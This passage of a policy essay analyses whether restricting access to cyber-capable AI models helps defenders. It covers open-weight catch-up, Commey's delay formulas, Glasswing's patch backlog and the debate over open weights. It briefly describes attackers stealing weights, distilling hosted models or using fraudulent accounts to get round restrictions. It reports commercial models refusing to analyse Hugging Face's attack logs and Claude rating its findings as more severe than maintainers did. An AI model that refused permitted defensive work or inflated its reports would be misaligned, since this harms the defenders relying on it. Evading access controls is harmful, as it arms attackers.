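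But Z.ai improved quickly without training a new base model. According to *GLM-5.3*, the model's Hugging Face page, it has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from later training. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks two months after GLM-5.2 came out, and Z.ai wrote that this ability developed faster than it had expected. Later training also uses chips, but this suggests that much of Z.ai's earlier lag in hacking came from putting its effort elsewhere.

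The Decoder gives safeguards a larger role, suggesting that they slow rival developers as well as stopping individual attackers. Anthropic's classifiers block requests for advanced attacks, so a developer that trains on Claude's answers gets few examples of such attacks. Kimi K3 could therefore match Western models on ordinary benchmarks but fail to build the most serious exploits, which is roughly what AISI and CAISI found.

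If that is right, open-weight models should be further behind in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI's figures fit this, showing a lag of six to seven months in hacking and four in general ability, though the figures cover different parts of 2026. CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 show the opposite, a lag of about four months in hacking and six overall. Moonshot's and Z.ai's models also improved rapidly at exploitation over a few months, which would be surprising if blocked answers had been the main obstacle. The companies may have found other teacher models, as Z.ai did when it switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.6.

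A cleaner test would compare two equally difficult skills that a closed model learned at the same time, where its developer blocked public access to one but not the other. If open-weight models regularly took longer to learn the blocked skill, the difference would estimate how much delay restriction adds. No developer seems to have published such a comparison. I think the lag exists because the weights are private, rivals' resources and priorities explain most of its length, and choosing which customers get access has so far added weeks rather than months.

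## When delay helps defenders more than attackers

Holding a model back for five months or so helps only if defenders gain more from the delay than attackers do. This is far from guaranteed, because restriction also keeps the model from most defenders, and some attackers may get around it first. Commey has worked out mathematically when a delay helps.

### Who gets a substitute first

Commey considers two groups left out when a developer gives its model only to chosen users. Skilled attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through intermediaries. Ordinary defenders, such as small organisations and the volunteers who maintain free software, often lack these options. Commey assumes that each group eventually gets an adequate substitute, at a random time. The rates, in successes per year, are λS for skilled attackers and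 λD for defenders.

A constant rate means the chance of success next week is the same however long a group has already waited. The average wait in years is 1 divided by the rate. Commey's example values are λS = 0.95 and λD = 0.70, which give average waits of about 13 months for skilled attackers and 17 months for defenders. Because the actual waits vary by chance, defenders would still get a substitute first about 42 percent of the time.

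Commey compares the groups by how long each can expect to have the capability, giving less weight to later years. The total for a group with rate λ is λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)), where ρ is the yearly discount rate. At ρ = 0.35, the total is 2.09 for skilled attackers and 1.90 for defenders, compared with 2.86 for a group that has the capability from the first day. The total rises with λ, so restriction gives skilled attackers more discounted time with the capability than defenders exactly when λS is greater than λD.

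Access restrictions could easily hinder defenders more than attackers. A criminal can get around them with a stolen key or a fraudulent account, which a law-abiding hospital can't use. Even organisations with legitimate access may find that a model won't help when they need it, as Hugging Face did when commercial models refused to analyse its attack logs.

The comparison shows only who waits longer, which is not enough to decide whether the developer should release the model to everyone. With Commey's values, restriction makes skilled attackers wait about a year on average, while release would give them the capability at once. Whether that delay justifies what defenders lose depends on how much harm the attackers would do with the capability and how much the defenders would prevent. Release also helps attackers who had no other way to get the capability, and nobody can reverse it if it turns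 out badly.

Commey's second calculation compares how much attackers and defenders gain from release by a given date. Release makes no difference to people who would have had a substitute by then anyway. The chance of still not having one after t years is e^(−λt). With the example values, this is 39 percent for skilled attackers and 50 percent for defenders after one year, so release adds more to the defenders. If attackers get substitutes slowly (λS = 0.2) and defenders get them quickly (λD = 1.5), the figures are 82 and 22 percent, and release adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers as to the defenders.

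Those figures assume the capability is equally useful to both sides. With λS = 2 and λD = 0.5, only 14 percent of attackers would still lack a substitute after a year, compared with 61 percent of defenders. But if the capability is five times as useful to an attacker as to a defender, attackers gain slightly more from release overall than defenders do.

The argument for releasing a model is strongest when a skilled attacker already has an equally good one, as a state with its own AI industry might. Restricting access then deprives defenders of the model without hindering that attacker. The remaining reasons to restrict access are to stop less capable attackers and to avoid a release that can't be undone.

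### Whether chosen defenders finish in time

A developer can also give defenders a head start through a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders have the model before the public does. Having the model protects nobody until the defenders have used it to put protection in place. Commey calls the window a success if they do so before skilled attackers get a substitute and before the public release. The chance of success is

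μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

where μ is the rate per year at which the chosen defenders get protection into use, and τ is the length of the window in years. The first part is the chance that defenders would beat attackers if the window never closed. The second is the chance that one side or the other has finished by the time it does close.

If μ = 2.5, defenders need 4.8 months on average. With λS = 0.95 and a window of half a year, the first part is 2.5/3.45, or 0.72, and the second is 0.82, so the window succeeds about 60 percent of the time. If defenders instead need two years on average and attackers only three months, the window succeeds only about 11 percent of the time, whether it lasts one year or forever.

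The last three rows of the table use λS = 2.4, an average wait of five months, which is close to the lag of open-weight models in hacking tests.

| Case | Defenders' average time to deploy | Attackers' average wait | Window | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commey's example rates | 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 6 months | 60% |
| Slow defenders, fast attackers | 24 months | 3 months | 12 months | 11% |
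| Five-month attackers | 4.8 months | 5 months | 6 months | 47% |
| The same, with a longer window | 4.8 months | 5 months | 12 months | 51% |
| The same, with faster defenders | 1 month | 5 months | 6 months | 83% |

Doubling the window adds only four percentage points, while cutting the deployment time to a month adds 36. So a developer that wants its window to succeed would do better to help defenders test and install repairs than to extend it. Commey recommends tying the end of a window to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems.

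The five-month figure is only an illustration because, as Commey warns, the lag between releases is not the same as the time attackers need to get a substitute. A small criminal group may need longer, while a state that has stolen the restricted model doesn't have to wait for a rival's release.

The constant rate also fits some routes to a substitute better than others. With an average wait of five months, it implies an 18 percent chance that attackers get a substitute in the first month. That may be reasonable for theft, which could happen on any day, but open-weight models have taken at least three or four months to catch up. If attackers always got a substitute after exactly five months, defenders who need 4.8 months on average would finish first 65 percent of the time instead of 47 percent. So the formula is probably too pessimistic about defenders' chances when attackers mainly wait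 for an open-weight release.

It is too optimistic in another way, because it treats the chosen defenders as one group with one deployment. A bank may finish deploying in a week while a water company takes a year, and organisations outside the group may get no protection.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Oracle's Gambit* why defenders need a head start. An attacker has to find a software flaw and write the attack, while a defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five kinds of security expert and estimate, from benchmark results, how likely each AI model was to complete each step within a week.

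By these estimates, an attacker with Mythos Preview needs about 7 weeks on average to prepare an attack on a single flaw. A defender with the same model needs about 10 weeks to ship a patch, so the attacker is usually ready first. If the attacker has only the older Opus 4.6, preparing the attack takes nearly 12 weeks and the defender's patch tends to come first, though installing it everywhere takes about 9 more weeks.

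In simulations by Landolt and colleagues, attacks became about a quarter more frequent when both sides switched from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview at the same time, and defenders were hardly better off overall. Giving defenders each new model first was the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of the variations they tried. For Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weeks, which cut the frequency of attacks by about a fifth.

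The 168 days are not a reliable target. They depend on an assumed cost of delay, and a version with one flaw instead of two gives 84 days. More importantly, Landolt and colleagues assume that attackers stay one generation behind until the window closes. Commey drops that assumption, and evidence from 2026 suggests this was right. GLM-5.3 came 129 days after Mythos Preview, and Anthropic considers the two similarly strong at building exploits.

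### Comparing four release policies

Commey also compares four policies by subtracting their total harms from their total benefits. Controlled access keeps the model on the provider's computers. When the defender-first window ends, the developer publishes the weights with default safeguards. The other two policies publish the weights immediately, one with default safeguards and the other with hardly any. In the table, a score closer to zero is better, and the units have no meaning outside the comparison.

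| Policy | Score with example values | Best policy, medium ranges | Best policy, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window, then safeguarded open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% of cases | 23.7% |
| Safeguarded open weights at once | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights at once | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Commey assumed these values rather than estimating them from data. The best window lasts 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum allowed, and is only slightly better than immediate safeguarded release. Commey tested how much the ranking depends on the assumptions by trying 2,048 combinations of 13 values, drawn from narrow, medium and wide ranges. Controlled access is best in 7.7 percent of the narrow cases but 32.3 percent of the wide ones, so an analyst could make controlled access look like a rare exception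 or a leading option by choosing the ranges. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, so they don't measure the probability that a policy is right.

The results are more useful for showing which assumptions matter. Within the medium ranges, controlled access is best in 25.3 percent of cases when skilled attackers are slowest to find substitutes and 12.9 percent when they are fastest. The amount of opportunistic misuse matters much more, raising the share from 2.5 percent when misuse is lowest to 38.2 percent when it is highest. The general benefits of openness, such as privacy and competition, also have a large effect. Controlled access is best in 6.5 percent of cases when Commey assumes these benefits are large and 31.5 percent when they are small.

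The case against controlled access depends partly on how Commey defines it. In Commey's example values, controlled access has 18 percent of the defensive reach of open weights, and the selected group in a window has 48 percent. Those figures are plausible for a programme with 200 members, but much too low for a hosted model that anyone can use. Anthropic followed its own window with public hosting of Fable 5, a combination that isn't among the four policies. It would reach far more defenders than a closed programme while the provider kept control, so it might well score better than Commey's controlled access.

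Better data would help more than further calculation. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long skilled attackers take to get a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how much harm comes from attackers who could not act without a public release.

### Skilled and opportunistic attackers

Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. They won't steal weights or run thousands of fraudulent accounts, so in Commey's model they have almost no chance of getting a substitute when access is restricted. A public release therefore gives nearly all of them a capability they would otherwise lack. A policy that does little against a state may still stop many low-skilled attackers, and assessing it only against states would miss this benefit.

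Default safeguards on open weights also matter mainly against opportunistic attackers. In Commey's example values, these safeguards prevent 62 percent of opportunistic misuse but make defenders 13 percent less effective. Controlled access prevents 96 percent of such misuse. These figures are also assumptions, but it is reasonable to expect that a safeguard an expert can remove in an afternoon will still deter many non-experts.

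A company that restricts access to its model stops opportunistic attackers only until a comparable open-weight model becomes easy for them to use, which may be months after its weights first appear.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) drew a similar distinction for the publication of research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They argue that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it themselves. The size of the zone depends on what researchers publish. A scientific insight mainly helps experts, while ready-made attack code helps people who could never have written it. An AI agent that can carry out most of an attack by itself probably extends the zone to even less skilled people.

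Shevlane and Dafoe warn that a publication can be risky even if the most capable attackers don't need it. A state may have its own researchers, but many other attackers have less talent and computing power. Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether the publication tells defenders anything new, whether a good defence exists, and whether that defence can spread at a reasonable cost.

By these tests, publishing software flaws has usually helped defence, at least after the maker has had time to prepare a fix. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. The case for publishing is even weaker for nuclear research, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone protect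 against a nuclear weapon.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse would often resemble the locks more than the software, because it exploits habits that people can't easily change. Criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, for example, exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no programmer can patch. The software comparison has also become less comforting since 2020. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed that a patch may now reveal a flaw to attackers before it protects anyone.

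Commey's λS includes the chance that a rival developer publishes a similar model, but Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore the likelihood that somebody else will publish soon and ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. Otherwise every laboratory could point to the others and publish, correctly reasoning that its own restraint would make little difference.

Each approach suits different decisions. A company choosing how long to restrict one model has to take its rivals' plans as given, or it may plan a delay that attackers can avoid by using a rival's model. A government, or a group of companies making an agreement, can change those plans, so it would be a mistake for them to treat the present speed of diffusion as fixed.

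### Attack and defence in biology

Experts disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn found nine arguments in the literature for an attackers' advantage and nine for a defenders' advantage. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, gives some reason for hope. In its simple models of attacks on software flaws, growing investment by both sides favours attackers at first but defenders once investment is high enough. The intuition is that a program has a limited number of flaws, so a defender who repairs almost all of them leaves attackers little to find.

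People can't repair the human body in this way. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that biology favours the attacker because a pathogen spreads by itself, while defence requires people to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for whole populations. Unless the response is extremely fast, much of the damage happens before the response begins. In a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei wrote that defence against such pathogens takes years even in the best case, and gave the example of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use.

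A RAND report by Casey Aveggio and colleagues reaches a similar conclusion. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), a summary of the report, lists four advantages for attackers. Pathogens spread faster than vaccines reach people. Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while defending against it costs billions. An attacker can choose among more than 1,500 known human pathogens and many possible variants, while defenders must prepare for all of them. And attackers can fail repeatedly, while one failure by defenders could be catastrophic.

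The fifth asymmetry favours defenders, who have more money, better laboratories and easier access to knowledge. Access to AI affects this asymmetry more directly than the others. Openly releasing a model with expert skills in virology would give attackers a good part of what they lack, but it would not make vaccines much quicker to test and distribute.

By Commey's formula, if defenders need two years on average and skilled attackers about 13 months, a six-month defender-first window succeeds only 18 percent of the time, and an endless one 34 percent. Even these estimates are generous, because defenders may not know which pathogen to prepare for. In biology, restriction therefore has to help mainly by keeping the capability from attackers, and less by giving defenders time. Measures that work against many pathogens, such as cleaner indoor air, would make that time more useful.

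Amodei is most worried about people who strongly want to kill but have little skill. Someone able to make a biological weapon today is probably a trained scientist with a career to lose, and such people rarely want to kill at random. A model that guides an untrained person through each step would remove this protection. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI might already double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Restricting access is most likely to stop unskilled attackers, since they can't steal or train a substitute, but it won't keep such a model from them if another developer publishes one.

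Amodei thinks the best objection is that such people may not use the capability even if they have it. A biological attack takes months of patience, could infect the attacker, and can't easily target particular victims. These are fair reasons to doubt that attacks would follow immediately, and Amodei thinks this unlikely too. But he points out that the motive has to occur only once, and that ideological groups have shown plenty of patience.

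The contrary view is that broad access strengthens defence. Its best-known statement is Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. The signatories argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks, and that many independent teams will find and repair more flaws than a few companies can. They also regard a handful of closed models as single points of failure. They accept that nobody can recall published weights, but do not think this justifies prohibiting them.

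Eight of the eleven outside partners that launched Project Glasswing signed the letter, counting Amazon's signature for its subsidiary Amazon Web Services. They evidently see no contradiction between using a restricted model and supporting open ones. Many signatories sell chips, cloud computing or software that open-weight models make more valuable, while Anthropic earns money from restricted models. Commey notes that such incentives can distort the decision to restrict or publish a model. A company may restrict a model for revenue even if the delay protects nobody, or publish one to win users even if misuse harms others.

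The letter is fairly persuasive about software, where defenders are numerous and scattered, and Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 is a good example. But its only example of attackers and defenders comes from cybersecurity, and it doesn't mention biology. Amodei replied in the July statement that broad access seemed at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, and that developers should test this before release instead of assuming an answer.

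In biology, a stronger version of the objection is that restriction slows the people who make the defences. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND's plan for preventing a large AI-enabled attack would protect some of the same tools and datasets that contribute to new medical advances. A vaccine researcher who waits three months for approval loses three months of work. Vetting may still suit biology better than software, because governments, universities and drug companies do most biological defence, and they are easier for a provider to identify than thousands of volunteer programmers.

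The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* argues that the balance depends on who is fighting whom, and for what. Neither side of the debate over delay can therefore settle it by calling a whole field favourable to attack or defence. The same defence can help against one enemy and make another more dangerous. In the piece's example, a country owns contagious weapons but doesn't use them because the disease would spread back to its own people. A neighbour then builds an impenetrable wall, which keeps armies out but would also keep an epidemic in, so the country with the weapons has less reason to hold back.

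The tests that Amodei wants would only partly show whether broad access favours defence. Researchers can measure whether a model helps an untrained person plan an attack, though the work is slow and the results are ambiguous. They would also have to measure how much sooner the same model would help people put a vaccine or an early-warning system into use.

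## What defenders did with the time

Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and open-weight models had probably matched it by early November. In those seven months, defenders found software flaws far faster than they fixed them.

### From discovery to protection

A software flaw goes through six stages before a fix protects anyone. Someone finds it, confirms that it is real and reports it to the maintainers, the people responsible for the program's code. The maintainers write a fix and release it in a new version, which users then have to install.

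Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, making a fake bank site look genuine. The maintainers have released a fix, according to Anthropic. But each manufacturer that uses wolfSSL in its products has to build the new version into its own software and get it onto customers' devices.

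AI has sped up the first stage most. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 percent of the flaws in the CyberGym test at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. AI can also draft repairs. *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a single $1.2 million run in which an OpenAI system built 948 attacks that each gave full control of a Linux machine. The system also wrote a patch for every flaw involved.

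A person still has to check that a patch closes the flaw without breaking something else. Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, requires a person to approve every patch. Installing a patch can also mean taking a service offline, so operators tend to put it off. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026) reports that the two companies have released Shirudo, a free Linux tool that uses small shields written by AI to block attacks on a flaw while the service keeps running. This gives operators more time to install the patch, which they still need.

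### Project Glasswing's results

Anthropic's restricted programme produced two sets of results. The first comes from partners that searched their own software. By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed in total, so outsiders can't tell how typical Mozilla was in fixing what it found.

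The second set comes from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software, which outsiders can follow more closely. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of running totals and a ledger of individual findings. Each entry begins as a hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets outsiders check later that nobody has changed the details. The table shows the figures as of 2 November.

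| Number | What it counts | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| 37,966 candidates | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude models had produced since November 2025 | Most have had no human check |
| 6,376 reviewed | Candidates examined by outside security firms | About a sixth of all candidates |
| 6,009 confirmed | Reviewed candidates that the firms judged real (94.2%) | Includes flaws already known and flaws that maintainers won't fix |
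| 5,087 reported | Findings sent to the maintainers of 680 projects | 3,225 had no independent check |
| 629 patched | Reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix | Users may not have installed it |
| 217 marked fixed | Ledger entries with that status | Far below Anthropic's own count of patches |
| 4,866 more reported | Ledger entries reported but not marked fixed | Includes roughly 400 that maintainers have patched |

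The last two figures come from a critical review by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports his conclusion that the project was "overwhelming" maintainers with "underwhelming findings". About 4 percent of the reported findings have been fixed according to Garrity's figures, or 12 percent according to Anthropic's.

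Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that Garrity used the ledger's status labels and left out the dashboard's larger count of patches. It is unclear why the two differ so much. Anthropic normally waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing details, but that explains little of the gap. Its dashboard showed 421 patches in early September, when the ledger marked 202 findings as fixed. Most of the other 219 should have appeared in the ledger by November, but the number marked fixed rose by only 15. The dashboard's count of 629 is the better measure of repairs, though outsiders can't check all of it.

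Even by that count, repairs are falling behind. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) showed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches on 22 May. Over the next 164 days, Anthropic's totals grew by 3,491 reported findings and 532 patches, or about three patches a day. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the remaining 4,458 findings. Many of those will need no patch, so the real queue is shorter, but nobody knows by how much.

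Findings also wait in a queue before they are reported. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reviewed findings had reached maintainers. Some of the rest are duplicates or already known, but Anthropic acknowledges that many are real flaws it hasn't had the capacity to report.

Anthropic wrote in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the 75 serious flaws that maintainers had patched by then, out of 530 reported, so it would leave out the slowest repairs.

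### How good the reports are

A maintainer can lose hours on a report that turns out to be wrong. Anthropic sent 45 reports to Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. Of the 34 published by November, he had rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet decided on the other nine.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) treats this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's 94.2 percent accuracy figure. But the curl reports came through OSS Scanner, a service for projects that agree to receive findings without human review, while the 94.2 percent applies only to findings that outside firms have reviewed. The curl results are better evidence of what happens when Anthropic skips the review than of whether that figure is right. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*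 (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends the service only to those that can keep up with verified reports. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because it was receiving so many from all sources.

Claude also overstates how serious its findings are. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' for findings that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. This matters because overworked maintainers rely on severity ratings to decide what to fix first.

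The ledger marks 1,654 findings as duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, but Garrity misread the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. Better evidence for Garrity's concern is that maintainers had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them. Somebody else had evidently found at least some of those first, and an attacker could do the same.

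### The 2026 record

Glasswing accounts for only a small part of the changes in software security in 2026. By mid-November, public databases had recorded more than 100,000 flaws for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The higher count is partly good news, because maintainers often publish a flaw together with its fix.

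Attackers still exploit about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws. If that share holds while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles.

Large companies have sped up their repairs. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Every organisation that uses the software then has to test and install the fixes, and many are slow. Poireault's magazine reported in October that Moody's had found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, which would be more than half of a five-month head start.

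Faster patching can also cause outages. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws found by AI. Microsoft said AI had not caused its own outage, and officials found no evidence that the failures were connected. One confirmed case isn't enough to tell how often hurried patches break things, but it helps explain why a hospital or power company might test a patch for weeks before installing it.

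### Early access or better AI

Much of this would have happened without Glasswing. Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software before Anthropic released it to the public in February, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Anthropic's dashboard combines findings from several Claude models, including some from months before Glasswing began, so its totals don't measure what restricted access added.

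The public record shows little direct effect from Anthropic's work. By 9 November, VulnCheck had traced 442 CVEs, the standard public records of software flaws, to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the 93,450 published that year. The count leaves out many of the flaws that partners found and fixed in their own products, and those fixes could be most of Glasswing's effect.

Attackers had exploited two of the 442 flaws. Garrity sees this as evidence that the flaws were less dangerous than Anthropic suggested. But if defenders repair a flaw before attackers learn of it, attackers should rarely exploit it, so the low number could equally be a sign that defenders succeeded. At the general exploitation rate of 1.4 percent, attackers would have exploited about six. The difference between two and six is too small to show which explanation is right, especially as attackers may not have tried the newest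 flaws yet.

Mozilla provides the best evidence that early access helped. It found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla was searching much the same program both times, so much of the increase probably came from the better model, though it may also have searched harder the second time. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and complains that Anthropic has released too little detail for anyone to check. The Firefox comparison covers only Anthropic's models, so it doesn't fully answer Schneier.

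Mozilla's search also missed some flaws. In November, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Cyber model had helped find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026).

How quickly flaws get patched seems to depend more on who owns the code than on which model finds them. In three weeks, business customers patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Security, which then ran on the publicly available Opus 4.7. By about the same date, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic says much of the difference arises because companies repair their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a slower reporting process.

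### A head start for some

Glasswing therefore gave some defenders a useful head start but left others with a backlog of reports. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws months before anyone could download a comparable model. A volunteer with 45 unread reports had the same amount of time but much less capacity to deal with them.

An unrepaired flaw is less dangerous while only the finder and the maintainer know about it. The danger grows when attackers get models that can find the same flaw in public code. Attackers probably had such models by November, when at least 4,000 reported findings still had no patch. Some of these findings are false alarms, but any real flaws are now easier for attackers to find than they were in April.

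Several missing measurements would show how much the delay achieved. The most important is how many flaws the partners fixed, and how soon. Commey also recommends estimating how many of the people at risk are covered, but Anthropic publishes figures only up to the release of a patch. Its current totals combine reports from last week with reports from May. Anthropic could instead follow all the flaws it reported in a given month and publish the share patched after 30, 90 and 180 days.

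Another useful measure would be how often attackers find a flaw before defenders repair it. Anthropic could estimate this by checking whether the flaw behind each new attack discovered in use was already on its list of unrepaired findings. If many of these flaws were, faster reporting would have prevented some attacks.

### Gold Eagle

On 14 July 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearing house for software flaws found by AI. Trump's June executive order had called for it. Steptoe (2026) lists its members as the Treasury, the Defense and Homeland Security departments, the national cyber director, the NSA, and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency). They are supposed to keep organisations from duplicating each other's scans, confirm the flaws, decide which are most urgent, and coordinate the distribution of patches.

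A clearing house could ease the stages limited by how much work people can do. If five companies scan the same library, its maintainers may get five reports of one flaw, which the clearing house could combine. Cybersecurity Dive describes other ways it could help, such as telling infrastructure operators how to protect industrial machines that they can't patch. It could also publicise patches that users have written for old software versions that their makers no longer support.

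Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. That protection matters because a central list of unpatched flaws would be valuable to any foreign intelligence service. The administration had also proposed cutting CISA's 2027 budget by $700 million, according to the Stimson Center.

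The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun receiving reports of flaws and deciding which to handle first, according to Inside Privacy (2026). The government does not appear to have published any results since, such as how many flaws have been reported to Gold Eagle or how many it has helped fix.

### Using a delay to adapt

Repairing software is an example of the broader idea that society should prepare for a capability before it spreads. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the time available for this an "adaptation buffer", which starts when a few leading developers reach a capability and ends when it becomes widely available. She argues that trying to hold back a capability indefinitely would be futile and harmful, so governments should put more effort into making society resilient while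 the buffer lasts.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides such preparations into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy the damage afterward. In cybersecurity, police can deter attackers by arresting them, maintainers can patch flaws, and hospitals can keep backups of their records. Glasswing concentrates on patching. But some of the most useful preparations don't depend on access to a restricted model, since a hospital with tested backups can recover even from an attack on a flaw that no defender had found.

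In biology, an adaptation buffer would have to be much longer. The nearest equivalent to a patch is a vaccine, and testing one takes longer than designing it. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, but the US regulator authorised it only in December, after trials in tens of thousands of people. Using AI to speed up the design would have saved very little of that time.

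A delay of about five months would allow some preparations against biological threats but not others. A health service could buy masks for its staff or start testing sewage for unfamiliar pathogens in more cities. It could not build and license a vaccine factory, or improve the ventilation in most schools. Governments would need to start these longer projects before any model had the dangerous capability.

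Defenders against biological threats would also need to measure progress differently. A count of dangerous pathogens a model had identified would be even less useful than a count of unpatched flaws, and publishing the details could help an attacker. Better measures would be how many days it takes to detect a new outbreak, how many people a country can vaccinate in the first 100 days, and how many health workers have protective equipment that fits.

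## Proposals to limit dangerous use after the delay ends

Protective equipment and tested backups limit the damage once a dangerous capability has spread. Other proposals would limit how far the capability spreads, make open-weight models less dangerous, or slow the leading developers to give everyone more time. Several of these proposals became prominent in July 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models.

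### The dispute over open-weight models

The open letter Microsoft published on 24 July opposed such restrictions. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that OpenAI signed late and Anthropic did not sign.

Much of the case for openness is economic. A start-up or a hospital can adapt a downloaded model to its own work, keep its data on its own machines, and pay frontier prices only for the few tasks that need a frontier model. It also does not depend on one provider, which mattered to businesses that lost access to Fable 5 on a Friday evening in June. The signatories think openness also helps safety, because outside researchers can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They want rigorous evaluation, with protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

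Amodei replied three days later in a statement on Anthropic's website. He agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, and wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect US companies from competition but wouldn't prevent misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He also disagreed that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop.

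The signatories and Amodei are closer than they appear, and disagree mainly over what should count as a demonstrated harm. If a convincing test result is enough, they want something similar. If someone has to be hurt first, the rule fails for published weights, because nobody can recall them.

### Safety tests for all capable models

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June, compares AI regulation with the certification of aircraft. A qualified outside tester would assess every model trained with more than a set amount of computing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release only because of those dangers. In the July statement, Amodei applied the proposal to both open and closed models and exempted less capable ones, such as those from start-ups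 and universities.

Such a law would target the release of comparable open-weight models, the route that gives the most people a restricted capability at once. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, which is some evidence that the tests are feasible. But Moonshot was free to publish the weights regardless of the results. No government appears to have stopped a release of weights because of a test, so there is no direct evidence of how much misuse such a law would prevent.

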